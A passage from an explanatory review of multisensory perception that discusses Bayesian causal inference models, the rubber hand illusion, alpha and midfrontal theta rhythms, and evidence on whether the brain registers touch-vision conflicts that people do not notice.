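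The causal prior also has a large influence. Rock and Victor's lens reduced the visible width of their square by about 12 mm, and most people noticed nothing. In the worked example, a 12 mm discrepancy leaves only a 0.065 probability of one source, and the causal prior would have to be about 0.998 to raise this to 0.9. The comparison is rough, since the square was smaller than the bars and people held it differently. A prior that high is not absurd for someone grasping the object they seem to be looking at, but if the prior is chosen after the results are known, the model can fit a great deal of visual capture. A better test is to estimate the prior from some of a person's judgements and use it to predict the others.

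### How well the model predicts judgements

Körding and colleagues tested the model on 19 people, who saw a brief flash and heard a burst of noise at the same time. Each came from one of five positions between 10 degrees left and 10 degrees right. People pressed one button for where they saw the flash and another for where they heard the noise. With four adjustable numbers, the model explained 97 per cent of the variance in how often people chose each button, while a model that always fuses the senses explained 56 per cent. A model that never fuses them did much better than forced fusion but worse than causal inference. The best-fitting causal prior was 0.28, so these people seem to have treated a flash and a noise as separate events unless the evidence suggested otherwise.

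In another experiment, which Körding and colleagues reanalysed, people also said on every trial whether the flash and the sound had the same source (a unity judgement). The model explained 72 per cent of the variance in these judgements. People sometimes reported two sources even when the flash and the sound came from the same place. In the model, this happens because sensory noise may occasionally make a sound from straight ahead seem to come from 10 degrees to one side.

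When people reported two sources, they tended to point slightly farther from the flash than the sound really was. Körding and colleagues show that sorting the trials by people's reports is enough to produce this effect. Suppose the flash is 5 degrees to the right of the sound. If noise shifts the heard position to the right, the two seem close together and the person reports one source. The trials with two reported sources are then mostly those in which noise shifted it to the left, away from the flash. The same problem affects any experiment that compares trials on which people noticed a conflict with trials on which they did not, because the two sets of trials differ in sensory noise as well as in awareness, even if the stimuli were identical.

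The brain may decide separately for each property of an object whether touch and vision share a source. Fetsch and Noppeney (2023), in *How the brain controls decision making in a multisensory world*, describe an experiment by Badde and colleagues in which people saw and felt surfaces that varied in slant and roughness. How close a person came to combining the two senses optimally when judging slant did not predict how close they came when judging roughness. The brain might therefore treat the seen and felt size of a cup as one size while keeping its seen and felt materials separate.

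### The rubber hand illusion

In the rubber hand illusion, a person watches a brush stroking a rubber hand while another brush strokes their own hidden hand at the same time. Soon, most people feel the touch on the rubber hand and feel that the hand is theirs. According to the causal inference account, the brain has attributed what the person sees and what they feel to a single hand. The illusion involves touch on the skin and proprioception but no active exploration of an object, so it tests the account on bodily signals rather than on haptics.

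Samad, Chung and Shams (2015), in *Perception of Body Ownership Is Driven by Bayesian Sensory Inference*, argue that the model explains why the stroking matters. The distance between the rubber hand and where the person feels their real hand to be is evidence for two sources. Strokes seen and felt at the same time are evidence for one source, and can outweigh the difference in position.

In *Uncertainty-based inference of a common cause for body ownership*, Chancel, Ehrsson and colleagues (2022) tested the model on individual people. Of 18 volunteers, 15 experienced the illusion reliably enough to take part. Robots tapped the index fingers of the rubber hand and the hidden hand six times each over 12 seconds, either together or with one hand tapped 150, 300 or 500 milliseconds before the other. Augmented-reality glasses covered none, 30 per cent or 50 per cent of the scene with flickering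 white dots. After each series of taps, participants said whether the rubber hand had felt like their own.

People reported the rubber hand illusion on 94 per cent of trials when the taps on the rubber hand and their real hand coincided, and on about 20 per cent when the taps were half a second apart. Visual noise made the illusion more common. When the rubber hand was tapped half a second after the real one, people reported the illusion on 10 per cent of trials with a clear view and 29 per cent with the noisiest view.

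This version of the model uses the measured delay between the seen tap and the felt tap. The true delay is zero if there is one hand and can vary widely if there are two. The person says yes when one source is more probable than two, which happens whenever the measured delay is below a limit that grows with sensory noise. With the average values that Chancel and colleagues estimated, including a causal prior of 0.80, their formula gives a limit of roughly 275 milliseconds for the clear view and 415 milliseconds for the noisiest.

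A simpler observer would use the same limit however noisy the view was. Both models fitted the ownership judgements quite well, but causal inference predicted them better, explaining about 62 per cent of the variation compared with 60 per cent for the fixed limit. In a separate session, the participants judged whether the taps were simultaneous, and for those judgements the evidence barely favoured causal inference. Sensory uncertainty therefore seems to matter for the feeling of ownership, but it is less certain that people take it into account when they judge timing.

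Fitting the two sets of judgements also required different causal priors, 0.83 for ownership and 0.65 for simultaneity. People were more inclined to feel that the hand was theirs than to say that the taps coincided, though those with a high prior in one task tended to have a high one in the other. Chancel and colleagues suggest that the priors differed because a human-looking hand in a natural position is a likely source of both sight and touch, while a brief touch and a brief visual event could easily coincide by chance. They acknowledge that the task itself, or people's guesses about what the experimenters wanted, may also have affected the priors.

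The participants presumably knew throughout that the rubber hand was not theirs. The "belief" that touch and vision share one source is a quantity in a model of perception, and a person can feel its effects while believing the opposite.

### A brain rhythm that changes tolerance for delay

In one experiment, the brain's alpha rhythm, which runs at roughly 8 to 13 cycles a second, affected how large a delay between touch and vision people tolerated. According to one theory, each cycle works somewhat like a frame of film, so a faster rhythm lets the brain separate events that are closer together in time. D'Angelo, Lanfranco and colleagues (2026), in *Parietal alpha frequency shapes own-body perception*, tested this with the rubber hand illusion in three groups of people who had all first shown that they could experience the illusion.

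In each experiment, people judged both ownership and simultaneity at different delays. The researchers fitted a bell curve to each person's percentage of "yes" answers and used its standard deviation as the "temporal binding window", which is wider for people who tolerate longer delays. In the first experiment, with 30 people, those with wider windows for simultaneity also tended to have wider windows for ownership (a correlation of 0.66).

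The second experiment recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 46 people. Those with a faster alpha rhythm over the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, had narrower windows. The speed of the rhythm on the left side during the tasks had a correlation of −0.65 with the window for ownership and −0.63 with the window for simultaneity. The rhythm's speed at rest also predicted both windows, but the rhythm's strength predicted neither.

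To find out whether the rhythm causes the difference, the researchers passed a weak alternating current through the scalps of another 30 people. Each person had three sessions on different days. The current alternated at 8 cycles a second in one session and 13 in another, for 40 minutes each. The third session was a sham, in which the current ran only for a few seconds at the start and end. Participants could not tell real stimulation from the sham.

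| Stimulation | Ownership window (ms) | Simultaneity window (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 cycles a second | 208 | 156 |
| Sham | 165 | 125 |
| 13 cycles a second | 138 | 101 |

Both windows were about 1.5 times as wide with slow stimulation as with fast. A cycle at 8 per second lasts about 1.6 times as long as one at 13 per second, so the change is about the size expected under the film-frame theory if the rhythm largely followed the current.

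D'Angelo and colleagues then fitted the causal inference model to find out which part of it the rhythm affected. In the second experiment, people with a faster rhythm had less uncertain timing information, but their causal priors were not reliably different. For the stimulation experiment, the researchers compared a model in which the current changed sensory uncertainty with one in which it changed the causal priors. The two models explained 97.1 and 97.2 per cent of the variation, and the researchers seem to have preferred the first mainly because it had six adjustable parameters instead of eight.

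The stimulation results are good evidence that the speed of the rhythm affects how people judge delays between sight and touch. They are weaker evidence that the parietal cortex is responsible, because no other area was stimulated for comparison and the rhythm over the premotor cortex also predicted ownership windows. The effects ranged from none to marked, depending on the person. D'Angelo and colleagues acknowledge an earlier study by Buergers and Noppeney that found no relation between alpha frequency and sensitivity to timing, within vision or across the senses.

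If the effect is real, the same discrepancy between touch and vision can be stronger evidence of two objects for one person than for another. Someone with a slower rhythm might miss a delay because their timing information is too imprecise to reveal it, whether or not that information reaches consciousness.

### When and where brain activity matches the model

Under this model, the brain may work in stages. Each sense first produces an estimate, the brain then works out what the estimate would be if there were a single source, and the final estimate takes into account how probable a single source is. *The neural dynamics of hierarchical Bayesian causal inference in multisensory perception* (Rohe, Ehlis and Noppeney, 2019) looked for these stages in the timing of brain activity. The study used sight and sound, so its results apply to touch only by analogy.

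Twenty-three people received one to four flashes together with one to four beeps and reported how many flashes they saw or how many beeps they heard. Extra beeps often make people see extra flashes, but the effect weakened when the two numbers were very different. A causal inference model fit the reports better than models of complete fusion or complete separation for all but one participant.

The researchers then used the fitted model to predict how similar any two combinations of flashes and beeps should be at each stage. They compared these predictions with the similarity between patterns of electrical activity on the scalp. From about 120 to 500 milliseconds after the first flash and beep, the activity best matched the estimate from vision alone. From about 450 milliseconds, it increasingly matched the final estimate, which takes into account whether there was one source or two. The probability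 of one source was also related to brain activity between 260 and 640 milliseconds, but more weakly than the estimates were.

This fits the proposed order, but the stages are not clearly separated. The estimates are highly correlated, so activity that matches one will usually match the others to some extent. Rohe and colleagues also point out that the visual estimate may have stood out because activity from visual areas is easier to decode at the scalp.

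Scalp recordings show when brain activity happens but are poor at showing where. Rohe and Noppeney (2015), in *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, used brain scans to study people locating flashes and sounds. Visual and auditory areas represented the locations as if the flashes and sounds had separate sources. The back of the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal cortex, represented them as if they had one source. Activity matched the final estimate only further forward in the groove. For touch, Chancel, Iriye and Ehrsson (2022), in *Causal Inference of Body Ownership in the Posterior Parietal Cortex*, fitted the model to the brain activity of 30 people during the rubber hand illusion.

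The brain may not explicitly represent the probability that touch and vision have a single source. Liu, Huang and Zeng (2026), in *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, conclude that scans and scalp recordings cannot yet distinguish a brain that calculates this probability from one that behaves as if it did. They consider recordings from single cells in monkeys more direct evidence. In one such study, cells in the premotor and parietal cortex responded to the size of the conflict between seen and felt arm position, and their activity varied with how strongly the monkey combined the two on each trial.

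The same discrepancy can also lead to different beliefs about its source from one moment to the next, depending on the state of the brain beforehand. In the flash experiment, people combined the senses more when their alpha rhythm was weak just before the flashes began, or when the numbers of flashes and beeps had been similar on the previous trial. The model captured both effects as a higher causal prior.

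### Is there a probability below which people notice?

Causal inference models use the discrepancy between touch and vision to estimate the probability that both report one object, but they don't specify when that estimate becomes conscious. The brain could use a probability of 0.76 to shift the seen and felt heights towards each other while the person is unaware of both the probability and the discrepancy. Körding and colleagues conclude that inferring causes "is not limited to conscious, high-level cognition". That is plausible given how quickly and easily people do it, but their experiments recorded positions and unity judgements, not whether people were aware of making an inference.

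The simplest way to add awareness to the model is to suppose that people notice a conflict when the probability that touch and vision share a source falls below some value, such as one half. This would explain why noise hides conflicts, why context matters, and why someone might notice a discrepancy on one trial and miss an identical one on the next. Models of unity judgements already include such a cut-off, but it is an added rule for turning the probability into an answer. Sun, Chen and Zeng (2026), in *Decoding self-motion*, stress that the same probability can lead to different responses, depending on whether people average the two possibilities, choose the likelier one, or choose each in proportion to its probability.

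The bar experiment allows a rough test. With the illustrative priors, the probability of a single source falls below one half when the measured heights differ by more than 8.3 mm. Because of sensory noise, the measured difference would exceed this limit on about a quarter of trials with a true discrepancy of 6 mm, and on about one in forty trials with no discrepancy. Over hundreds of trials, the four participants should have noticed many conflicts, yet afterwards they reported none. Either the cut-off is much lower than one half, or the causal prior is much higher than 0.8, or people who are busy judging height can miss a conflict they would have reported if asked.

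If people noticed conflicts at a fixed discrepancy, however noisy their senses were, that would count against the proposal. *Bayesian comparison of explicit and implicit causal inference strategies* (Acerbi, Dokka and colleagues, 2018) compared a fixed cut-off with one based on probability. Eleven people felt themselves move in one direction while a display suggested movement in the same or a different direction, with three levels of visual reliability. Everyone's answers about whether the directions matched depended on the discrepancy, but not everyone clearly used a cut-off based on probability. In another task, the same people judged only whether they were moving left or right. Several people's answers in this task were consistent with fusing the two senses regardless of the discrepancy, and only the combined data from both tasks ruled this out. A person's estimates can therefore look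 like complete fusion even if that person can report many of the discrepancies when asked.

The rubber hand illusion creates a different difficulty because it can survive delays of up to 300 milliseconds, which people can notice. If one cut-off governs both judgements, a single probability cannot be high enough for the hand to feel like one's own and low enough for the person to notice the delay. However, Chancel and colleagues collected the two judgements in separate sessions, so they did not show that people felt ownership and noticed the delay on the same trial. Defenders of the proposal can answer that the hand and the taps have separate probabilities, as the different priors suggest. Abdulkarim and Ehrsson (2015), in *No causal link between changes in hand position sense and feeling*, also found that where people feel their hand to be does not determine whether the rubber hand feels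 like theirs. But if every judgement has its own probability, the proposal has to specify in advance which one governs noticing, or it could explain any result.

One could also defend the proposal by arguing that some of Rock and Victor's participants noticed the conflict because their mistrust of the apparatus had lowered their causal prior. To test this, experimenters would need to measure the probability people assign to touch and vision reporting one object, without relying on reports of conflict. They could estimate it from how far people's judgements of seen height shift towards felt height, and then change what people attend to or expect to be asked. If people noticed more conflicts while their height judgements implied the same probability, something else must affect noticing.

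A person can also notice a conflict without doubting that there is only one object. The café customer whose cup looks like china but feels like plastic still believes there is one cup, and someone wearing new spectacles may notice that a door frame looks tilted but feels upright. In the basic model, one source means that both senses measure the same value without systematic error, and two sources mean that the values are unrelated. The model could represent a conflict within one object if it included a third possibility, a single object that one sense measures with a systematic error. Experimenters could test this by asking after each trial whether the person saw and felt the same thing, and whether it looked the way it felt. If people often answered yes to the first question and no to the second, noticing a conflict could not depend on a low probability of one source.

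## Conflict signals in the brain

When a bar looks taller than it feels, brain activity could reflect the conflict in at least two ways. The brain might respond more strongly the more the felt height differs from the height it predicted from looking. This is a *mismatch*, which many researchers call a prediction error. Alternatively, the brain might respond because two incompatible interpretations are active at once, such as that there is one bar and that there are two. This is *competition*, and it can also arise between two responses, such as reporting the seen height or the felt height.

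A mismatch and a competition between interpretations can each occur without the other. Someone who steps down onto a stair that isn't there feels the mismatch as an immediate jolt, without first hesitating between two views of the staircase. A line drawing of a cube can flip between two orientations even though nothing on the page has changed or defied expectation.

The two signals should also change differently as the discrepancy between touch and vision increases. In the worked example of causal inference, one bar and two bars were equally probable at a discrepancy of about 8.3 mm, and two bars were almost certain at 15 mm. A mismatch signal should be nearly twice as large at 15 mm as at 8.3 mm, whereas competition between the two interpretations should peak at 8.3 mm and almost disappear by 15 mm.

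A mismatch signal would therefore show how much touch and vision disagree, and the brain could use that to correct a movement or an estimate. A competition signal seems a better reason to look again, because it would show how unsettled the interpretation is.

### Conflict monitoring and the anterior cingulate cortex

The best-known account of competition in the brain is conflict monitoring theory, which the psychologist Matthew Botvinick and four colleagues set out in 2001. According to the theory, the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, detects when incompatible responses are active together. *Common sources of linguistic conflict engage domain-general conflict control mechanisms* describes the next step in the theory, in which the anterior cingulate engages the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes, either directly or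 through a small brainstem area called the locus coeruleus. The lateral prefrontal cortex then helps to resolve the competition.

Most of the evidence comes from tasks in which one feature of a stimulus suggests the wrong answer. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. In the Simon task, they might press a left-hand button for a dot that appears on the right. In the flanker task, they report the direction of a central arrow while the arrows around it point the other way. People respond more slowly in these cases than when the features agree, and activity in the anterior cingulate increases.

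These tasks create competition between responses, whereas a bar that looks one height and feels another first creates a conflict between stimuli. The original theory allowed for such conflicts, but researchers have only recently begun to test the idea, according to *The role of conflict processing in multisensory perception* (Marly, Yazdjian and Soto-Faraco, 2023), which reviews several studies of sight and sound. Activity in the anterior cingulate increased when people watched McGurk videos and when a flash and a sound came from different places. In one brain-scan study, however, activity there was higher for matching pictures and sounds than for mismatching ones. That study presented the two kinds of pairs in separate blocks, so people may have got used to the mismatches.

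Activity in the anterior cingulate changes with errors, expected effort, expected reward and pain as well as with conflict, so it isn't proof of a conflict. Marly and colleagues think the region probably does something more sophisticated than monitor for conflict. One proposal is that it weighs the benefits of a planned action against its drawbacks.

### What midfrontal theta can show

Electrodes on the scalp can pick up a sign of the same process more quickly and cheaply. This sign, called midfrontal theta, is rhythmic activity of about 4 to 8 cycles a second, recorded along the midline of the head, near the front of the top. Its power rises in Stroop, Simon and flanker tasks when the features conflict. Researchers often treat this rise as a measure of activity in the anterior cingulate.

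But theta power also rises without any competition between responses. *Strong mnemonic prediction errors increase cognitive control, attention, and arousal* reports that it rose when something failed to match what people had predicted from memory, and rose more for strong predictions than for weak ones (standardised effects of 1.28 and 0.85). Researchers therefore cannot use theta power alone to determine whether the brain has registered a mismatch or a competition. Theta power also rises with novelty and punishment. *Opposing effects of childhood abuse and neglect on neural performance monitoring* found no reliable difference in theta between congruent and incongruent trials, and concludes that theta "is not specific to errors or conflict".

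*Uncertainty, Cognitive Control and Theta‐Band Activity* discusses a common interpretation of midfrontal theta as a general "surprise signal", which indicates that something needs to be done but not what. If this is correct, a rise in theta while someone handles a misleading object would not show which sense the brain relies on, or even that the senses disagree.

Theta might also reflect how long people take to respond. They are slower on incongruent trials, and a brain area that works for longer will usually show more activity in total. In a simulation, bursts of theta were equally strong on all trials but lasted longer on incongruent ones, and the longer bursts produced more power. Other researchers then reanalysed the real data, comparing only trials with response times within the same 50-millisecond window, and the effect of conflict remained.

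Beldzik and Ullsperger (2024), in *A thin line between conflict and reaction time effects*, tried to settle the matter by recording scalp activity and scanning the brain at the same time, while people did Stroop and Simon tasks. After allowing for response time, they found a strong effect of conflict in the pre-supplementary motor area, which lies just above the cingulate cortex. The results for theta were partly null. In an earlier analysis of the same recordings, conflict-related theta did not increase along with activity in either the cingulate or the pre-supplementary motor area, so the source of theta is also in doubt.

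Other evidence makes it unlikely that theta is only a measure of time. Studies of conflict have found positive, negative and zero correlations between theta and response time, according to *Target Amplification and Distractor Inhibition*. In *Midfrontal theta as an index of conflict strength*, people chose between two attractive options or two unpleasant ones, and they decided faster on trials with more theta. In *Frequency Band-Specific Electrical Brain Stimulation Modulates Cognitive Control Processes*, an alternating current at theta frequency reduced the relative slowing caused by conflict, but it did so by making people slower when there was little conflict. The current may have made the brain respond as though a conflict were present.

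Midfrontal theta is therefore useful for comparing conditions that differ only in whether the senses agree. It cannot identify a conflict by itself, and its definition does not imply that the person is aware of one.

### Locating a sound beside a misplaced light

Marly and colleagues tested whether a conflict between the senses produces the same signs as a Stroop task. They reasoned that the interpretations "one source" and "two sources" compete, much as responses do in a Stroop task. They therefore predicted slower responses and higher theta activity when a light and a sound come from different places. Both effects should peak at intermediate separations, where it is hardest to tell whether the signals belong together.

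Five lights and five loudspeakers stood in an arc about 68 cm from the participant, from 12 degrees left to 12 degrees right. On each trial, a light and a tone came on together for a tenth of a second, either at the same position or up to 24 degrees apart. Participants reported where the tone came from by pressing one of five keys with the left hand, then said whether the light and the tone came from the same place. Each participant judged 500 pairs.

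The researchers measured response times in one experiment, where people located the sound as fast as they could. They recorded brain activity in another, where people waited a second before answering so that preparing to press a key would not contaminate the recordings. Both experiments showed the usual ventriloquist effect, in which the light shifts the apparent position of the sound towards it. The shift was about 65 per cent of the distance between them when they were 6 degrees apart and 20 per cent at 24 degrees. People judged the light and sound to come from one place about 90 per cent of the time when the two were aligned, and this fell towards zero as the separation grew.

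| Comparison | Time to locate the sound (55 people) | Midfrontal theta (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| All displaced pairs against all aligned pairs | 807 against 731 ms | Higher for displaced pairs |
| Only pairs that people judged to come from one place | 748 against 719 ms | No reliable difference |

The overall delay appeared in 53 of the 55 people, but the rise in theta appeared in only 31 of 49. Theta peaked within 250 milliseconds of the light and sound, long before people were allowed to answer, and its estimated source was close to the anterior cingulate. Marly and colleagues place this peak after the brain seems to form a fused estimate and before it settles on a final one, although these times vary between studies.

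Among aligned trials, those with long response times showed no more theta than those with short ones, which suggests that theta does not merely reflect slow decisions. However, people in this experiment had to wait before answering, so the time of the key press is a poor guide to how long they took to decide.

The delay has other possible explanations. A light beside the wrong loudspeaker also points to the wrong key, so the competition could be between finger movements rather than between interpretations. Marly and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot exclude this, despite the delay before answering in the second experiment. An aligned light also gives precise information about where the sound is, so part of the 76-millisecond difference may reflect faster responses to aligned pairs, not slower responses to displaced ones.

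### Did the brain register conflicts that people missed?

The second row of the table bears most directly on unnoticed conflict. When people said that a light and a sound had come from the same place, they took 29 milliseconds longer to respond if the two had actually been apart. This was true of 45 of the 55 people. The separation must have affected some process in the brain even on trials where people reported none.

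People may still have noticed the separation to some degree, since they could only answer yes or no and nobody asked how sure they were. Someone who faintly suspected a separation might have hesitated over the sound and then answered "same place" anyway. Such trials would raise the average response time even if the separation didn't slow people down when they suspected nothing.

A rise in theta on these trials would have been a brain response to a conflict that people did not report. Marly and colleagues found no reliable rise, but this result is too weak to show that theta rises only when people notice the conflict. The overall effect of displacement on theta was modest, at 0.43 standard deviations, compared with 1.74 for response time. For pairs that people judged to come from one place, the effect on response time fell to 0.93, roughly half. If the effect on theta shrank in the same proportion,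 it would be about 0.23, and an experiment with 49 people would miss an effect of that size about half the time.

Sorting the trials by people's judgements also made an effect harder to find, because those judgements depend partly on sensory noise. When people judged a displaced pair to come from one place, noise may often have left little discrepancy for the brain to register. Most of these pairs would also have been only slightly displaced, because people rarely judged widely separated pairs to come from one place.

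If theta depended on noticing the conflict, it should have been higher when people reported two places than when they reported one, for pairs with the same separation. Marly and colleagues fitted a statistical model that included both the separation and the judgement, and found that the judgement had no reliable effect on theta. So the experiment gives no good evidence either way about whether theta depends on awareness.

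The results only partly supported their more specific prediction, a peak at intermediate separations. People were slower at 12 degrees than at 6, and faster at 24 degrees than at 18. After the researchers allowed for people's judgements and the finger they used, separations of up to 12 degrees slowed responses, while at larger separations people were about as fast as with aligned pairs. The competition account, unlike simple mismatch, predicts this pattern.

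The brain recordings did not confirm the predicted peak in theta. Average theta was highest at intermediate separations and slightly lower at the largest, but no two separations differed reliably after correction for multiple comparisons. The differences closest to reliable were between aligned pairs and pairs 18 or 24 degrees apart, and a mismatch signal would also produce those differences. The response times therefore favour competition, but the brain recordings cannot distinguish competition from a mismatch signal.

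### Early taps and shifted hands

That experiment tested only conflicts between sight and sound, so its results apply to touch only by analogy. Other researchers have recorded brain activity while people moved their hands or bodies, and two of their experiments involved stimulating the skin.

*Visuo-haptic prediction errors* (Gehrke, Terfurth and colleagues, 2024) describes recordings from 19 people who reached for and tapped a cube in virtual reality. In one block of trials, the cube turned red when they touched it. In another, a small motor also vibrated under the fingertip. Eleven people did a further block in which an electrical pulse to a forearm muscle added a sense of force. On a quarter of the trials, all the feedback came before the virtual finger reached the cube.

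Early feedback changed the electrical response over the front and middle of the scalp about 170 milliseconds later. It also changed slower rhythms around the time of the tap. People moved their hands similarly in both kinds of trial, so movement differences are unlikely to explain the response.

An early vibration creates a conflict between touch and vision, since the finger feels contact while the eyes still see a gap. When there was no vibration, the cube still turned red too early, but this conflicted only with what participants expected. Gehrke and colleagues tested the effect of early feedback across all the conditions together, and the effect of the type of feedback separately, so their analysis doesn't show whether touch made the mismatch response larger. They also deliberately made the early feedback conspicuous by triggering it much farther from the cube than the distance at which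 people in an earlier study could detect a visual mismatch. Participants therefore probably noticed many of the conflicts, and the recordings provide little evidence about unnoticed ones.

*EEG Theta Dynamics within Frontal and Parietal Cortices for Error Processing* (Arrighi, Bonfiglio and colleagues, 2016) reports a prism experiment that included both small and large errors. Twelve male students reached for small lights on a table while wearing plain lenses or prisms that shifted the view by 5, 10 or 15 degrees. A mask hid the first 60 per cent of each movement. When the hand came into view, it was off course by an average of 3 degrees with the weakest prism and almost 14 degrees with the strongest. The students then corrected the movement and reached the target.

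The researchers split each person's reaches into those with larger and smaller errors. Theta rose about 200 milliseconds after the hand appeared, but only in the reaches with larger errors. When they sorted the reaches into 20 groups, from smallest error to largest, theta did not rise reliably in about the first nine groups. In the later groups, it grew with the error.

Arrighi and colleagues suggest that the brain corrects small errors automatically, using parietal and premotor areas, and that larger errors also engage frontal areas involved in attention and control. Such a threshold could plausibly be one part of the shift from automatic correction to attention and control. However, each group contained only about six usable reaches per person, so small increases in theta would have been hard to detect. A signal that grows steadily from zero can appear to have a threshold if noise hides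 the smallest responses.

Large errors were also the most surprising, because they occurred mainly in the first few reaches after the experimenters changed the lenses without telling the students. Theta could therefore have risen in response to the novelty of the situation as well as the size of the error. The experimenters also did not ask whether the students had noticed anything, so the point at which theta rose may not be the point at which the students became aware of an error.

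It is also uncertain which conflict theta reflected. It might have been a mismatch between the predicted and seen movement, the gap between the hand and the target, or a conflict between the hand's seen position and its position according to proprioception. Arrighi and colleagues think the first is most likely but do not rule out the others. They also cannot separate detecting the error from correcting it, because theta began to rise about 50 milliseconds before the correction and larger errors needed larger corrections. Two other studies they discuss prevented people from correcting their movements and still found frontal responses that grew with the error, so these responses evidently do not require a correction.

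### A mismatch that begins over visual cortex

If mismatch signals and competition signals are different, they might begin in different parts of the brain. *Visuomotor mismatch EEG responses over occipital cortex of freely moving human subjects* (Solyga, Zelechowski and Keller, 2026) provides evidence that some mismatch signals begin in sensory areas. Participants walked through a virtual corridor while wearing a headset and a wireless electrode cap. Every 10 to 15 seconds, the view froze for half a second while they kept walking.

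The freeze produced a large response over the occipital cortex, the visual area at the back of the head, which peaked after 180 milliseconds. To find out how much of this came from the picture alone, the researchers had people sit and watch a recording of the same kind of walk, including the freezes. The response was much smaller, even in people who watched a recording before they walked, so familiarity with the freezes cannot explain the difference. Eye movements and changes in walking speed came too late to be the cause.

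Responses over the front of the head came later. People slowed down by about 14 per cent in the first five freezes, roughly half a second after the view stopped, and by about 6 per cent in the last five. The frontal response weakened over the same period, while the occipital response changed less. Solyga and colleagues suggest that visual areas detect the mismatch and frontal areas reflect how the person adapts to it.

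This is one of the clearer signs that a brain can still register a discrepancy after it has largely stopped reacting to it. But most of the response was at frequencies below theta, and none of the eight electrodes was on the midline of the scalp, where midfrontal theta is strongest. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the freezes also produced the signal that Marly and colleagues measured.

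Some people described a sudden, striking movement of the whole visual world when the picture had actually stopped. One said, "The world suddenly flew forward!" These people were vividly aware of something odd, but they experienced it as an event in the world rather than a disagreement between what they saw and how they were moving. Evidently, a strong mismatch signal can accompany a conscious experience without giving the person an accurate idea of the conflict.

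Walking involves proprioception, the sense of balance, and pressure on the feet. Solyga and colleagues did not separate these, and none of their participants explored an object by hand.

### Turning touch down and vision up

The rubber hand illusion provides more direct evidence about touch. In *Balancing the Senses*, Rossi Sebastiano, Poles and colleagues stroked a rubber hand and the participant's hidden hand for 12 seconds at a time, together or alternately. Immediately after each period, they measured how strongly the brain responded to a simple stimulus, which was an electrical pulse to a nerve in the real arm in one experiment and a flash of light in front of the rubber hand in the other.

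After synchronous stroking, which produced the illusion, the brain responded less strongly to the pulse and more strongly to the flash. The changes came late, mostly between 140 and 320 milliseconds after the stimulus. Earlier research suggests that brain activity in this period is related to awareness of touch and sight. People who felt the illusion more strongly tended to show a greater reduction in the earlier part of the response to touch (a correlation of 0.59 at one electrode).

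Rossi Sebastiano and colleagues conclude that the brain resolves the conflict by weakening touch and strengthening vision, so that people feel the touch where they see it. The timing of the measurements leaves open whether these changes cause the illusion or result from it. In either case, the changes do not appear to signal the conflict itself, because they accompanied the illusion rather than tracking the amount of disagreement. Alternate stroking makes touch and vision disagree in time as well as in place, yet the responses after it did not differ reliably from those with no stroking.

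In Rock and Victor's demonstration of visual capture, the people who saw the square as a rectangle may have had a conflict signal that soon faded because the brain had given less weight to the evidence from the hand. Nobody recorded their brain activity, and neither the rubber hand experiments nor Gehrke's involved an object that felt one shape and looked another. For haptics in the strict sense, the link between a conflict signal and noticing the conflict is still a hypothesis. The closest evidence, which includes the recordings from single cells in monkeys, is about limb position.

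### When the brain has both signals but no sign of a conflict

A discrepancy doesn't always produce a measurable conflict signal. In *Trial by trial dependencies in multisensory perception* (Kayser and Kayser, 2018), 18 people judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right while a sound moved in the same or the opposite direction. They were more accurate when the two agreed, but the researchers found no reliable difference between agreement and conflict in the brain's averaged electrical response to the stimuli.

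There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. Conflict responses typically occur 200 to 600 milliseconds after a stimulus, but Kayser and Kayser could examine only the first 400 because some people answered soon afterwards. They also did not test midfrontal theta. *Mapping Executive Function Performance Based on Resting-State EEG in Healthy Individuals* notes that increases in theta mostly do not line up from one trial to the next. When researchers average the raw recordings, the peaks on some trials cancel the troughs on others, so a real increase in theta can vanish.

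Other analyses of the same recordings did find effects of the conflict. When sight and sound agreed, activity in visual areas carried more information about the direction of the dots. People also benefited less from agreement if sight and sound had disagreed on the previous trial. The same thing happens in flanker tasks, where conflict monitoring theory explains it as an increase in control after a conflict. Here, though, the researchers traced it to the right inferior frontal cortex, on the outer side of the brain, and not to the anterior cingulate, the region usually linked to conflict.

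*Preserved sensory processing but hampered conflict detection when stimulus input is task-irrelevant* (Nuiten, Canales-Johnson and colleagues, 2021) offers stronger evidence that a conflict can go unregistered. Two groups of 24 people heard the Dutch words for "left" and "right" from a loudspeaker on either side during six different tasks. The word could conflict with its location, as when "left" came from the right.

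The researchers trained a computer program to identify from brain recordings which word a person had heard, where it had come from, and whether the two agreed. When people had to respond to the word, the program could identify all three, and the information about conflict was mainly in the theta frequency range. When people instead ignored the sounds and judged whether dots were moving up or down, the program could still identify the word and its location, but not whether they conflicted. In a Bayesian analysis, the data from this task were about 6.5 times as probable without a conflict signal as with one, which is moderate evidence that there was no such signal.

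The brain could register the conflict even when it was irrelevant to the task. When people listened only for unusually quiet sounds, the word and its location didn't matter, but the brain recordings still contained information about whether the two agreed. This signal was weaker when people ignored the sounds and judged whether dots were moving left or right, a task whose possible answers overlapped with the words. It disappeared only when no feature of the sound was relevant to the task or related to the responses. Nuiten and colleagues conclude that attention to one feature of an object spreads to its other features, and that the brain needs this attention to detect a conflict between them.

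The up-and-down task contained a discrepancy but produced no detectable conflict signal. The brain processed both conflicting features, but there was no sign that it compared them, even after extensive practice with the conflicting sounds. The recordings might have missed a weak or deeply buried signal, but they were sensitive enough to pick up each feature separately.

These experiments involved only hearing, and the conflict was between a word's meaning and its location, not between two measurements of the same property. If touch works similarly, someone absorbed in a newspaper might hold a plastic cup that looks like china without their brain ever comparing how it feels with how it looks. But Rock and Victor's participants were attending to the square's shape, so inattention probably doesn't explain why most of them noticed nothing. Touch may also differ from an ignored sound. A person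 holding a cup has to keep adjusting their grip, so what their fingers feel is relevant to what they are doing even if they are thinking about something else.

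## Correcting for a conflict without noticing it

Researchers can look for signs of an unnoticed conflict in people's movements as well as in their brain activity. If someone's hand corrects for a distorted view while the person insists that nothing is wrong, some process in the brain must have responded to the distortion.

### Drawing a straight line with a slanted movement

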